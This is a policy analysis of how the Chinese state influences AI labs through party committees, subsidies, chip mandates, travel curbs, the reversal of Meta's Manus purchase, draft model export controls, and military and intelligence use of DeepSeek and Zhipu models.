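Party committees are much more common than golden shares but have weaker formal powers. The Party's constitution calls for a Party organisation in any workplace with at least three members, and China's Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for its activities. In a state-owned enterprise, the Party committee considers major business decisions before the board does. In a private company, it is supposed to ensure the firm follows the law and the Party's policies, and to lead the trade union, but it has no legal right to overrule the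 directors. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance all have Party committees. Almost any lab with several hundred staff will employ three Party members, so the existence of a committee is weak evidence of who makes the decisions. The committee's membership matters more. At ByteDance, Party secretary Zhang Fuping has also served as editor-in-chief, which gave the Party's representative a management job in content, the area of most interest to the Party.

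Few of the people who build the models appear to be Party members. WireScreen found that seven of the 52 people on a February 2025 list of leading figures in Chinese AI were members, and those seven were officials, laboratory directors and one chief executive. Entrepreneurs more often hold seats in the national legislature or its advisory body. Cheng and Lim treat these seats as a source of soft state influence, but businesspeople also use them to lobby. Tencent's founder, Pony Ma, has submitted more than 50 policy proposals, and Baidu's Robin Li has pressed for rules that would help its driverless cars.

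Cheng and Lim conclude that the state influences strategy while leaving founders to run their companies. Their evidence fits that conclusion, but it shows the channels of influence more clearly than the results. They document board seats and committees, and say that companies adjust because they are aware of political expectations, but do not identify a decision that a state director changed. They say that public documents cannot capture every channel and that they did not try to measure outcomes. Their sample also leaves out ByteDance and all the start-ups in WireScreen's study. Their ownership table shows no state equity at Tencent, despite the golden share in a subsidiary, because it mostly covers parent companies.

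### Subsidies and state customers

Cheng and Lim also describe the state as a regulator that often prefers paying companies to giving them orders. Local officials advance their careers by promoting growth and new technology, so cities compete for AI companies with grants, tax relief and cheap land. This gives companies that can move to another city some bargaining power. Shenzhen set aside up to 500m yuan ($69m) a year for research and model training, and another 200m to encourage the use of AI. Guizhou, a poor province with cheap hydropower, offers low-cost electricity and vouchers for computing power. Some cities also relax rules. Wuhan allowed Baidu to run commercial driverless taxis before there was national legislation on who would be liable for an accident, and by 2024 Baidu had more than 400 there.

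These sums would help a young start-up a lot but a leading one very little. Shenzhen's annual budget for model research and training is about 0.5% of what DeepSeek raised in October. In 2025 RAND listed among Beijing's tools an $8.2bn state fund for AI start-ups and a national network meant to pool computing power from public and private data centres. It concluded that private companies were responsible for most of the industry's growth and that the state had allocated AI chips wastefully.

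The state is also a large customer, particularly for surveillance and "smart city" systems. Earlier researchers had argued that police contracts help AI companies innovate by giving them government data. Cheng and Lim found contracts that forbid companies from keeping the data. When the railway police in Nanjing bought a facial recognition system from Yitu, the contract required the company to hand over the source code, return all data and keep no copies. Under its contract to run a government cloud in Sichuan, Huawei faces a penalty of 30% of the contract's value if it fails to return or destroy government information. Cheng and Lim accept that informal data-sharing may take place despite such terms, but they attribute the companies' innovation to agencies paying them to build customised products.

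Selling to the state can make a company dependent on it. Revenue at SenseTime, a facial recognition company, fell 10.6% in 2023 as income from smart-city projects dropped and public customers left bills unpaid. Officials have less leverage as customers over developers that publish their models' weights, because a ministry can run a DeepSeek model on its own servers without paying DeepSeek.

Two committees of the US House of Representatives see a more deliberate policy behind this funding. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), produced with the Homeland Security Committee, followed seven months of inquiries into why American companies use Chinese models. The chairmen's foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, concludes that Chinese developers increasingly "answer to Beijing". It describes developers that sustain heavy losses with the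 help of state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing, while charging prices that American competitors struggle to match. It also cites researchers at a Chinese state academy who described the approach as combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". New licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

The committees and the two scholars agree on much of the evidence, including minority state stakes and public subsidies, but disagree about how much power these give the state. DeepSeek's finances only partly support the committees. State investors supplied 19% of its money over the two rounds and technology companies supplied about 42%, so private businesses are paying for more of its cheap models than the state is. Selling below cost to win customers is also an ordinary strategy for a start-up with rich backers.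 The evidence better supports the committees on the direction of change, because the state's share of DeepSeek's funding rose from 2% in the first round to 27% in the second.

An earlier report on DeepSeek by the select committee, published on GovInfo in 2025, relied more on associations. It cited security researchers who found code linking DeepSeek's login page to China Mobile. According to CyberScoop, it also noted that DeepSeek belongs to a state-sponsored technology corridor in Hangzhou and has ties to Zhejiang Lab, a state-linked institute. Membership in a local development zone is weak evidence of control, since Chinese cities offer it to many start-ups. China Mobile's role has since grown. According to Yicai Global, it supplied about 7.7% of DeepSeek's second funding round, making it one of the largest contributors after Tencent and CATL.

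### Pressure to use Chinese chips

The clearest evidence of state steering is over chips, because officials have asked companies to give up better equipment. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips. After persistent technical problems, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's to run the model. The following month, the newspaper reported that the CAC had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. In November 2025 it reported that several provinces were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used domestic chips, but not for those that used foreign ones.

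DeepSeek has since moved closer to what officials want. It has helped Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers improve how well their products run powerful models, according to Mint, and its V4 model of April 2026 runs on Huawei chips. Running a finished model is much easier than training one, so running V4 on Huawei chips does not prove that DeepSeek can do without Nvidia. DeepSeek also has commercial reasons to cooperate, because American export controls could cut off its foreign supplies at any time and a working Chinese alternative would protect it.

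Other labs have found ways to keep using Nvidia's chips. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites the consultant Paul Triolo as saying that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more than others on data centres abroad. Analysts expected Huawei to fill only part of the gap by 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that losing all its overseas computing power could lengthen the time between the company's major releases from about six months to more than a year.

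## How Beijing controls staff travel, foreign takeovers and model exports

Officials only partly succeeded in pressing the labs to use Chinese chips, but they have firmer powers to stop people, companies and technology from leaving China. During 2026 they told some AI staff to ask permission before travelling abroad, reversed the sale of a start-up to an American company, and drafted export controls for the most capable models. China's security laws support all three measures, but the last two are based directly on its rules for foreign investment and trade.

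### Permission to travel

In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, though they could still go. Some engineers at private companies also had to report their foreign trips but did not necessarily need approval.

Officials went further in 2026. According to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg story from May, some people at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, including founders, researchers and executives, now need approval before they go abroad. China's state-owned companies have long held their senior executives' passports, and the government has restricted travel by nuclear scientists and prominent academics for years, but applying such rules to private firms is unusual. Officials choose whom to restrict by their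 importance to the country as well as by rank and employer, so a junior engineer who can train a large model could need permission when a senior manager does not.

Bloomberg's May story relies on anonymous sources. Alibaba, DeepSeek and the industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg's questions, and Bloomberg could not determine how many employees the curbs covered. In September the press reported that officials had extended the requirement to employees' families, and new exit rules took effect on September 15th.

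Travel approval protects the knowledge engineers have built up over years about which training methods work, which is hard to protect in any other way because it leaves with them. But Bloomberg pointed out that the curbs could also make it harder for Chinese companies to recruit, and that engineers with international ambitions might go abroad earlier in their careers. They would then leave before officials considered them important enough to stop.

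### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, such as market research or coding, with little supervision. Xiao Hong founded its parent company, Butterfly Effect, in China in 2022. The agent attracted worldwide attention in March 2025, and Chinese state media celebrated the company as the next DeepSeek, according to *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) by the American law firm O'Melveny.

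In July 2025 Manus announced that it had moved its office from Beijing to Singapore, according to Fortune (2026). It took its core employees along and dismantled its Chinese operations. Chinese technology companies sometimes make this move when Chinese and American rules conflict. On December 29th 2025 Meta bought Manus for about $2bn. Fortune (2025) reported at the time that Manus would end its remaining services and operations in China.

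Chinese regulators began examining the deal almost at once, starting with the commerce ministry, MOFCOM. Government statements from January 2026 indicate that officials were considering the rules on technology exports and on sending data abroad. In March the authorities barred Xiao and his co-founder Ji Yichao from leaving China, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026). CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* attributes the news of the exit bans to the Financial Times.

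On April 27th the NDRC prohibited the purchase and told the parties to reverse it. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons. The office that runs China's security reviews of foreign investment issued the order under measures dating from 2021, which let the NDRC review a deal even if nobody notified it, and attach conditions to the deal or forbid it.

Officials probably chose the investment measures because they allowed a quick decision with no explanation, according to O'Melveny's lawyers. Export controls and data rules do not give regulators the power to reverse a change of ownership. China's competition authority could have stepped in, but it would have needed evidence of harm to competition and would have had to publish its reasoning. The NDRC had never before used the investment measures to undo a completed deal. Its order referred to the Manus "project" instead of naming a company, which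 the lawyers took as a sign that officials were focusing on the Chinese business behind the Singapore registration.

Meta said the purchase had complied fully with the law, but it obeyed the order. By June it had stopped sharing data with Manus, shut the start-up's employees out of its internal systems and forbidden its own staff to use Manus for company projects. The founders were then trying to raise $1bn to buy the company back, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). In August a group of earlier investors bought Manus for $2bn. A person close to Manus told Caixin that the buyers included Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG (*Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer*, 2026). Benchmark, an American venture capital firm that had been the largest shareholder before Meta, did not take part.

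As part of the separation, Manus told some users that it had to delete data they had created since Meta's purchase, and gave them until August 23rd to download a copy. It became independent again on September 1st, with its founders still in charge and still working on general-purpose agents, according to Key4biz's *Meta, la startup AI Manus torna indipendente dopo il blocco dell’acquisizione* (2026).

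No court in Singapore or California had to enforce the Chinese order, because Meta complied. The exit bans probably contributed to that, since a buyer of a young AI company is paying largely for its founders, and two of them could not leave China. The case is strong evidence that the party-state can reach a company that has moved its headquarters and most of its staff abroad, at least while it still has power over key people.

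The Manus case is much weaker evidence that the state controls how the company is run. The NDRC decided that Meta could not own Manus, but nothing in the public record suggests that officials replaced the managers or changed the product, and the known buyers had commercial reasons to invest. Manus also built agents and was never a frontier lab, so its case does not show how Beijing would treat a company that had trained the world's best model, though it is hard to imagine officials being more relaxed about the sale of such a company.

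### From private talks to a draft list

In June 2026, while Meta was separating itself from Manus, officials began closed-door talks about foreign access to China's best models. MOFCOM led the talks, and the NDRC, Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu took part, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026). The options ranged from simple registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

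Reuters reported on the talks on July 7th. According to a summary by RANE (2026), a risk analysis service, officials were considering licences for both closed and open-weight models. They also discussed making the theft or leaking of model technology an offence under the 2015 security law, and restricting funding for AI start-ups. The Financial Times published a similar account. The consultancy Trivium China highlighted one idea in it, preventing foreign factories from making chips designed by Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance.

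On October 16th MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to an export-control catalogue that the government has kept since 2001. Of these, 23 are in AI and the rest are in biomedicine and solar power. Companies may not export "prohibited" technologies and need a licence to export "restricted" ones. The government previously used the catalogue in a dispute over TikTok, adding algorithms in 2020 after the first Trump administration threatened to ban the app unless it sold its American business, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

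The proposal was milder than the summer's reports had suggested. It would make it easy to send chip designs to foreign factories, and it would not restrict foreigners' online use of Chinese models. MOFCOM said in an interview reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) that it had listened to the main companies before drafting. The companies may have talked officials out of the harsher options, much as they did with the CAC's rules on generative AI in 2023, or those options may never have had much support.

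### What the draft covers

Six of the 23 AI technologies would be prohibited exports and 17 would be restricted, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide from the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The prohibitions cover AI that writes malicious code and hides it from security software, if it performs above set levels and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They also cover high-performance agents used in such systems, and models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class of data in Chinese law. The restricted technologies, which would need a licence, include tools for finding software flaws, certain chip designs, and methods for linking more than 10,000 AI chips into one cluster.

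For a frontier lab the most important entry is the one on large models. It would require a licence to export a model's weights, source code or architecture, or the techniques for training it and running it efficiently, if the model meets any one of three tests:

- Its developer used at least 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP) to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters, meaning individual weights.
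- It ranks in the world's top ten when the company exports it.

No released Chinese model had met the first test by October 20th, according to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. The largest had used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold, because Chinese labs have less compute than American ones. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and a California safety law use the same threshold.

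The parameter test covers more models than the compute test. ChinaTalk counted four Chinese models above two trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. To save compute, Chinese labs often build large models that use only a small share of their parameters for each task, so a model can have a great many parameters and still fall far short of 10^26 FLOP in training. A developer could avoid the parameter test by stopping just under two trillion, but the trend is toward larger models. In September, Alibaba announced plans for models with five to ten trillion parameters.

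The ranking test is the vaguest and could be the widest. A model can qualify on overall performance, a specialised skill, worldwide use, safety, training efficiency or "others", as judged by mainstream testing organisations and large industrial platforms. The draft does not name any of them, and existing rankings often disagree. A cheap and popular model could therefore need a licence even if it is well behind the frontier. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, when Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* examined the draft for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute.

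The Straits Times' October article said the size and ranking tests apply to models trained on "important data", a less sensitive class than core data. The law firms instead treat important data as a separate entry with its own exceptions, one of which applies when such data makes up no more than 0.1% of the total and the developer meets several other conditions. On their reading, a model trained entirely on public text could still need a licence because of its size.

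### Selling access and publishing weights

Whether a company needs a licence also depends on how the model reaches foreigners. MOFCOM's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. For a model that meets one of the three tests, the draft and the ministry's interview give these results:

| How foreigners get the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| They use it online or in an app, or run a light version on their own device | No licence |
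| The developer installs it on its own cloud servers abroad | Licence, with automatic approval possible |
| The developer installs it on servers abroad that others control | Ordinary licence |
| The developer publishes the weights for the first time | Licence, with automatic approval possible |
| They download weights that are already public | No licence |

A company that keeps its weights in China and sells access would therefore face fewer formalities than one that publishes them. This is odd for a government that promotes open-source AI, and MOFCOM tried to reassure developers by promising that automatic approval would let them export almost as soon as they reported. ChinaTalk pointed out that the exemption for public technology also gives developers a reason to release large models before the rules become final.

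Colville doubted that anyone yet knows how quickly "automatic" licences would be granted. China has used them for imported goods since 2004, usually taking ten working days, but it has no established procedure for technology exports. He expected officials to monitor open-source releases more than obstruct them, but warned that the system would let them delay or block a release in future. MOFCOM has slowed exports through licensing before. In 2025 it held up ordinary licences for rare earths, which are metals used in magnets and electronics, and badly disrupted supplies abroad.

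Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, software that lets AI models run faster and more cheaply. Colville thought DeepInfer arguably fell under the draft because it speeds up a model that topped a usage ranking. ChinaTalk wondered whether DeepSeek had asked officials before releasing it.

### What is in force

The controls were still a draft at the start of December 2026, after the public comment period ended on November 15th. Two law firms' notes, Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), dated December 1st, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated December 3rd, both describe the list as a proposal.

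One part of Announcement 48 took effect on the day of publication. Until the final list comes into force, a company must register with MOFCOM before it exports any of the 40 technologies, including exports that it had started but not finished. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), an American law firm's summary, lists the events that trigger the duty:

- The company transfers ownership of the technology to someone abroad.
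- It licenses technology in China for use abroad.
- The owner or controller of technology in China becomes a foreign entity.
- MOFCOM specifies some other case.

ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that included a duty to register, and suggested that officials were collecting data before deciding what should need an export licence. MOFCOM learns from registration who is sending what to whom, but registering is not a request for permission. The form covers the recipient, the end use and the technology's secrecy grade. It also covers exports made without a contract, a question that may be aimed at companies that publish their weights. Jincheng Tongda & Neal lists licensing model weights as an example of what a company must register, and most open-weight models come with a licence that foreigners can accept.

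ChinaTalk saw the registration requirement for a change of owner as a response to Manus. A similar sale would raise export control as well as investment questions. A start-up that copied Manus might have to register even before a sale, since moving its technology to a Singapore company would itself transfer ownership abroad. In the Manus case, officials stepped in only after the team had moved and Meta had paid.

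### Who would grant the licences

MOFCOM wrote the rules with the science ministry, but provincial officials may handle many of the applications. *Seeking Approval for Export and Import of Restrictive Technologies in China* (Lin and Zhao, 2010) describes a two-step procedure. Before serious negotiations with a foreign recipient, the exporter applies to its provincial commerce department, which reviews the proposal with the local science and technology department and has 30 working days to decide. If the commerce department approves, the exporter can negotiate and sign a contract. The exporter then submits the contract to the same department, which has another 15 working days to check it and issue the licence. Officials can refuse on national security grounds, and the procedure did not specify their criteria.

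That account is old, but the legal database China Justice Observer listed the 2009 licensing measures, the *Measures for the Administration of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, as still valid. If MOFCOM keeps the procedure, officials in Zhejiang would decide on applications from DeepSeek and Alibaba. They have an interest in helping the province's most famous companies, but they would be unlikely to approve an export that Beijing had told them to stop.

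Publishing weights does not fit this procedure, because it involves no negotiation, contract or particular recipient. MOFCOM will have to design a new procedure for automatic licences. If the central ministry issues them itself, it will also be able to delay them.

### Why the ministry says it is acting

MOFCOM presented the revision as routine, said it was not aimed at any country and pointed out that other major economies control such exports too. Its main argument was safety. The ministry said AI that writes and disguises malicious code could help criminals or hostile groups attack infrastructure, defence industries and government systems. It said it wanted AI to remain under human control. It also promised easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organisation, a Shanghai-based body that 29 countries joined as founders in July.

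Safety is a reasonable explanation for the entries on malicious code and software flaws, given how well GLM-5.3 could attack software. But it does not explain the controls on chip designs or on linking large clusters, and it only partly explains the parameter test. Those entries look more like protection of valuable technology. ChinaTalk sorted the AI entries into those that protect intellectual property and those that protect state security, and noted that Xi Jinping treats the two as connected. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told Bloomberg that the revision was "more than routine maintenance". He noted that China had a growing advantage in all three industries on the list.

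Beijing also has reasons to limit its use of the controls. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, describes Beijing's support for open weights as a way to hedge against American chip bans, build a larger market for Chinese chips, and spread Chinese technical standards in developing countries. Holding back the best models would set back all three aims.

### What the powers amount to

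The travel curbs and the Manus order are clear cases of the state compelling people and companies. Export licensing could become a way for the state to steer labs, since whether to publish a model is among a lab's most important strategic decisions. So far, MOFCOM is not known to have used the new rules to stop a release.

None of these powers lets officials decide what a lab builds. The draft does not limit the size or abilities of models that stay in China. Travel officials who keep a researcher in Hangzhou cannot make them work on a particular project. If the NDRC rejected a foreign owner, the lab's managers would still choose the training data and allocate the compute.

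Even so, restricting ways out of China probably makes other kinds of pressure more effective. A founder who disliked what officials wanted could once hope to move the company to Singapore, raise American money and perhaps sell to an American buyer. After Manus, few foreign companies will want to risk such a deal, and the founder may need permission to travel to discuss one. That leaves the lab more dependent on Chinese investors, including state-owned ones. The effect may vary between companies. Liang Wenfeng could raise billions at home largely on his own terms, but a smaller start-up whose only interested investor is a state fund would have much less room to refuse.

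## What is known of military and intelligence use

China's intelligence law requires companies to keep secret any help they give, but the PLA does much of its routine buying in public. Its units post requests for bids on a procurement website, and some of these notices name the AI models wanted. The notices are the best public evidence of military interest in Chinese models, but they leave out classified purchases, and a request does not prove that anyone delivered a working system.

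### What PLA units have asked for

The joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China released in November 2026 describes three purchases that the PLA sought to make. In October 2024 the PLA wanted Zhipu's models for an office network. In July 2026 it wanted DeepSeek for a cyber range, a simulated network on which troops practise attack and defence. It also wanted four families of models for a network cut off from the internet.

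Independent researchers have found similar requests. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), drew on thousands of AI-related PLA documents from the previous three years. The table combines their dated examples with those from the House report.

| Date | What the PLA wanted | Models named | Source |
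|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI for an office network | Zhipu | House Homeland Security Committee |
| March 2025 | A cyber range with "intelligent attack" functions, for a unit in Anhui province | DeepSeek and others | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling | DeepSeek, Qwen | McFaul and Bresnick |
| August 2025 | Translation, document writing, flight path analysis and image comparison | DeepSeek | McFaul and Bresnick |
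| July 2026 | A cyber range | DeepSeek | House Homeland Security Committee |

The two requests for cyber ranges are so alike that they may belong to one project. McFaul and Bresnick also found units that wanted DeepSeek to help command groups of drones and to support propaganda and "psychological attack". They concluded that the PLA was experimenting with the models on a wide range of tasks, but could not measure how much it used them. They were also arguing for tighter chip controls, so they had a reason to choose striking examples.

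*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a study for the Jamestown Foundation, found dozens of procurement notices over six months that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. These were a tiny share of the PLA's purchases, since the procurement site carries about 25,000 notices a day. Cheung had examined several hundred tenders in all. Reuters could not verify every tender, but its own search of notices and patents confirmed that PLA affiliates wanted and used Huawei's chips (Taipei Times, 2025).

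The largest of these studies, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), mostly covers the period before DeepSeek became famous. CSET's researchers collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024 and read a large subset closely. PLA units wanted software to predict political unrest, track American ships and submarines, make deepfakes and recommend decisions to commanders. Chinese leaders see such decision aids partly as a way to make up for weaknesses in the officer corps. Most requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. The researchers took this as a sign that the PLA was prototyping. They did not cite individual documents, which are sensitive and no longer online, so outsiders cannot easily check the evidence.

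Chinese institutions have themselves described more ordinary uses. PLA hospitals have used DeepSeek to suggest treatment plans, and a defence office in Nanjing published a manual on using it to plan evacuations, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2025). A senior designer of Chinese fighter jets said his team used DeepSeek in aeronautical research. Police forces are testing DeepSeek on video surveillance and case files, but Cheung and Lau found they mostly use it to draft documents.

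Chinese military researchers disagree about how useful DeepSeek would be in combat. Some at the National University of Defense Technology praised it for running on modest Chinese chips, which could make it suitable for drones that lose contact with their base. Experts at the army's artillery and air defence academy warned that the R1 model was too large for small platforms, and that the smaller V3 sometimes recommended attacking targets too aggressively. Other evaluators complained about delays and about tests with too few trials to support firm conclusions.

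### Military-civil fusion in practice

These purchases fit the policy of military-civil fusion, which aims to draw civilian technology, companies and universities into defence. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged defence factories to make civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the fusion policy in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a central part of his defence programme. Under Xi, the policy has emphasised helping the PLA use civilian inventions and letting private companies compete with the state-owned arms groups. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) reports that officials now use the term less often in public, but that their goals have not changed much.

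The PLA's contracts only partly support the view, common among politicians in Washington, that military-civil fusion is a fact rather than an aim. If it were a fact, the PLA ought to buy its AI from China's best AI companies. John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House select committee, wrote in January 2026 that fusion "erases the line between civilian and military development", as quoted in MeriTalk's *House China Chair Warns Nvidia Chips Are Powering China’s Military AI*.

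McFaul and colleagues studied 2,857 award notices for the PLA's AI-related contracts from 2023 and 2024, and looked closely at the 338 organisations that won at least two. Nearly three-quarters of these were companies that did not report any state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than state-owned companies or research institutes. But eleven of the top fifteen winners were state-owned companies or institutions tied to defence. Contracts averaged about $747,000 for state-owned companies and $170,000 for private ones.

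iFlytek Digital was the only private company with 20 or more contracts. It was once a subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek, and iFlytek executives still owned it after the two formally separated in 2021. Its projects for the PLA included a speech translation system and a decision aid for commanders. iFlytek therefore has a much better documented link to the armed forces than any of the start-ups that lead China's model rankings.

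The sums are also small. About three-quarters of the notices gave a price, and those contracts were worth a total of $535.5m over two years. That is less than 4% of what DeepSeek raised from investors in October 2026. Unless classified contracts are far larger, the PLA has little commercial leverage over a leading lab.

Military-civil fusion has run into other obstacles. State-owned arms groups have long-standing connections and get preferential treatment, and private companies once struggled to win any military work. McFaul and colleagues found that private bidders now succeeded about as often as state-owned ones (61% and 63%), but the notices listed only the three most competitive bids. They could not tell whether fusion policy had caused the change.

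DeepSeek's models have reached the PLA mostly through integrators, companies that install a model on suitable hardware and adapt it for the customer. One of the most successful is Shanxi 100 Trust, a private firm of 266 people that has clearance for classified work and builds its systems mainly on Huawei chips. In February 2026 the PLA's Cyberspace Force, which handles cyber operations, banned the firm from military procurement for a year for submitting false bidding documents. *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026), an article by Charles Sun in The Diplomat, reposted by QOSHE, treats the case as a warning against judging the PLA's abilities by the number of contracts it signs. Sun adds that purges have removed more than 100 senior officers, many over corruption in procurement, and weakened the offices that would normally check suppliers' claims.

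### Why use does not prove cooperation

Military use of a published model does not by itself show that its developer is working for the military. An integrator can download DeepSeek's weights and install them on a military network without contacting the company, which cannot monitor a model once it is published. The PLA can use published foreign models in the same way. Recorded Future (2025), an American security company, judged it very likely that the PLA's intelligence work used models from Meta and OpenAI as well as from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba.

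One buyer in the House report wanted four model families on one closed network, so it does not seem to depend on any of their makers. The 2024 request for Zhipu's models is harder to interpret, because Zhipu published some models at the time and kept its strongest ones closed. If the PLA wanted a closed model, Zhipu or a reseller would have had to supply it.

Reports linking Zhipu's models to Chinese state hacking are also inconclusive. In December 2026 American officials told the New York Times that they suspected hackers tied to China of using a tool called ARTEX against systems connected to the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department. An FBI alert had listed Zhipu's models among several that ARTEX uses, according to 世界新聞網's *CNN獨家：黑名單中企智譜 疑用Nvidia晶片練AI*, a Chinese-language account of CNN's reporting. But ARTEX is open source, and by early November researchers had found more than 1,600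 of its control panels exposed online. The FBI's alert did not attribute the government breaches to China, according to Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm*, and Beijing denies involvement. Even if Chinese spies used a Zhipu model, Zhipu would not necessarily have known.

Better evidence of cooperation would be a contract, payment record or credible witness showing that a lab had done at least one of the following:

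- trained or altered a model specially for a military or intelligence customer;
- given that customer a model, or an early version of one, that it had not published;
- assigned its own engineers to a military system.

If a Chinese lab stopped publishing its weights, the PLA would need this kind of help to use the lab's newest models, or would have to demand it by law.

### Zhipu's contacts

The House committees' most specific allegation is that people linked to a bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force visited Zhipu. According to CNN's account, relayed by 世界新聞網, people connected to a military hacking unit repeatedly visited the company's Beijing headquarters. The committees expressed "moderate confidence" in the claim, which in American intelligence assessments usually means that the information is credible and plausible but not corroborated enough for a firmer judgement.

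The public annex on Zhipu and the Cyberspace Force is less than a page long. The committees also produced a classified annex, which may contain more. The visits show contact but not its purpose, which could have been to watch a demonstration, negotiate a purchase or give instructions. No public evidence shows that Zhipu gave the visitors an unreleased model or its engineers' time. Neither Zhipu nor Beijing appears to have responded to the annex's claim. When the United States blacklisted Zhipu in 2025 for allegedly helping China's military with AI research, the company said the decision "lacked factual basis".

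An older connection to intelligence is better documented. From 2018 to 2021, four of Zhipu's five listed founders, including its chief executive, Zhang Peng, took part in a research project with the China General Technology Research Institute, which paid for part of it. Britain's security service, MI5, warned in September 2026 that the institute had "very strong ties" to the Ministry of State Security and existed mainly to fund research useful for spying. China's embassy in London called the accusation baseless.

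The project's final report, which Bloomberg found on a Chinese government website, describes tools to analyse social media and map people's connections. One goal was a database of "China-related key persons". Bloomberg's story, published in The Straits Times as *Z.ai founders worked on research funded by China institute*, cautioned that it was unclear what the founders knew about the institute's ties. The budget was only 2.94m yuan, a little over $400,000, and the work began before Zhipu existed. The project shows that the founders did research of interest to an intelligence agency, but it does not show that the agency directs the company.

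Zhipu's handling of software flaws in August 2026 is more recent and more troubling. The company had posted a list of flaws it had found in other companies' products. The consultancy Garnaut Global counted 2,436 in software from Microsoft, Intel, Google and other Western companies, and calculated that Zhipu had told the makers about only 5% of them. After ten days Zhipu replaced the list with a notice that the Chinese government would manage the flaws found by Zhipu's models through several databases, one of them run by the Ministry of State Security.

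Garnaut Global, run by two former national security officials from Australia and the United States, concluded that Zhipu had given China's main cyber-espionage agency access to the software flaws. Zhipu did not respond to Bloomberg's questions. If the account is right, this is the best public evidence that a leading Chinese lab has given an intelligence agency something of practical value. Zhipu may have had little choice about dealing with the authorities. But China's 2021 rule on software flaws does not explain why most of the makers heard nothing, because it lets whoever finds a flaw tell the product's maker.

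### American allegations about DeepSeek and Alibaba

In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations. The official said DeepSeek had gone beyond making its models freely available and had provided technology services to PLA research institutions. The procurement notices do not establish whether DeepSeek provided such services, and the official made no proof public. The official also counted more than 150 mentions of DeepSeek in procurement records of the PLA and its suppliers, which Reuters could not verify. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters.

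*DeepSeek's Background Raises Multiple Concerns* (Brazil, 2025) reports that an academic who taught DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, at Zhejiang University had worked on drone swarms and battlefield vehicles. He and Liang wrote a paper in 2011 about keeping a camera trained on a moving target. This is very weak evidence that DeepSeek, which Liang founded twelve years later, has military ties.

Moolenaar acknowledged in a January 2026 letter that when Nvidia's engineers helped DeepSeek get more out of its chips, "nothing in the public record flagged it as a military contractor". He took this as proof that military-civil fusion makes it impossible to tell civilian and military companies apart. But his argument would apply equally to every technology company in China, so it cannot show that DeepSeek in particular worked for the PLA.

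The accusation against Alibaba concerns its cloud business more than its Qwen models. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba gave the PLA customer data and AI services and helped it with operations against American targets. The newspaper could not verify the claims, and Alibaba called them completely false. A cloud company can see its customers' data and runs the servers they use, so if the PLA did use Alibaba's cloud in this way, Alibaba would find it much harder to claim it didn't know than would a lab whose model someone had downloaded.

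## Whether a Chinese lead would tighten state control, and how American labs compare

The evidence on ownership, exports and military use comes from years when Chinese labs trailed American ones. A lab with the world's strongest model would be both more useful and more dangerous to the party-state, so officials might give it less freedom than DeepSeek or Moonshot have now.

### Why a lead would invite closer control

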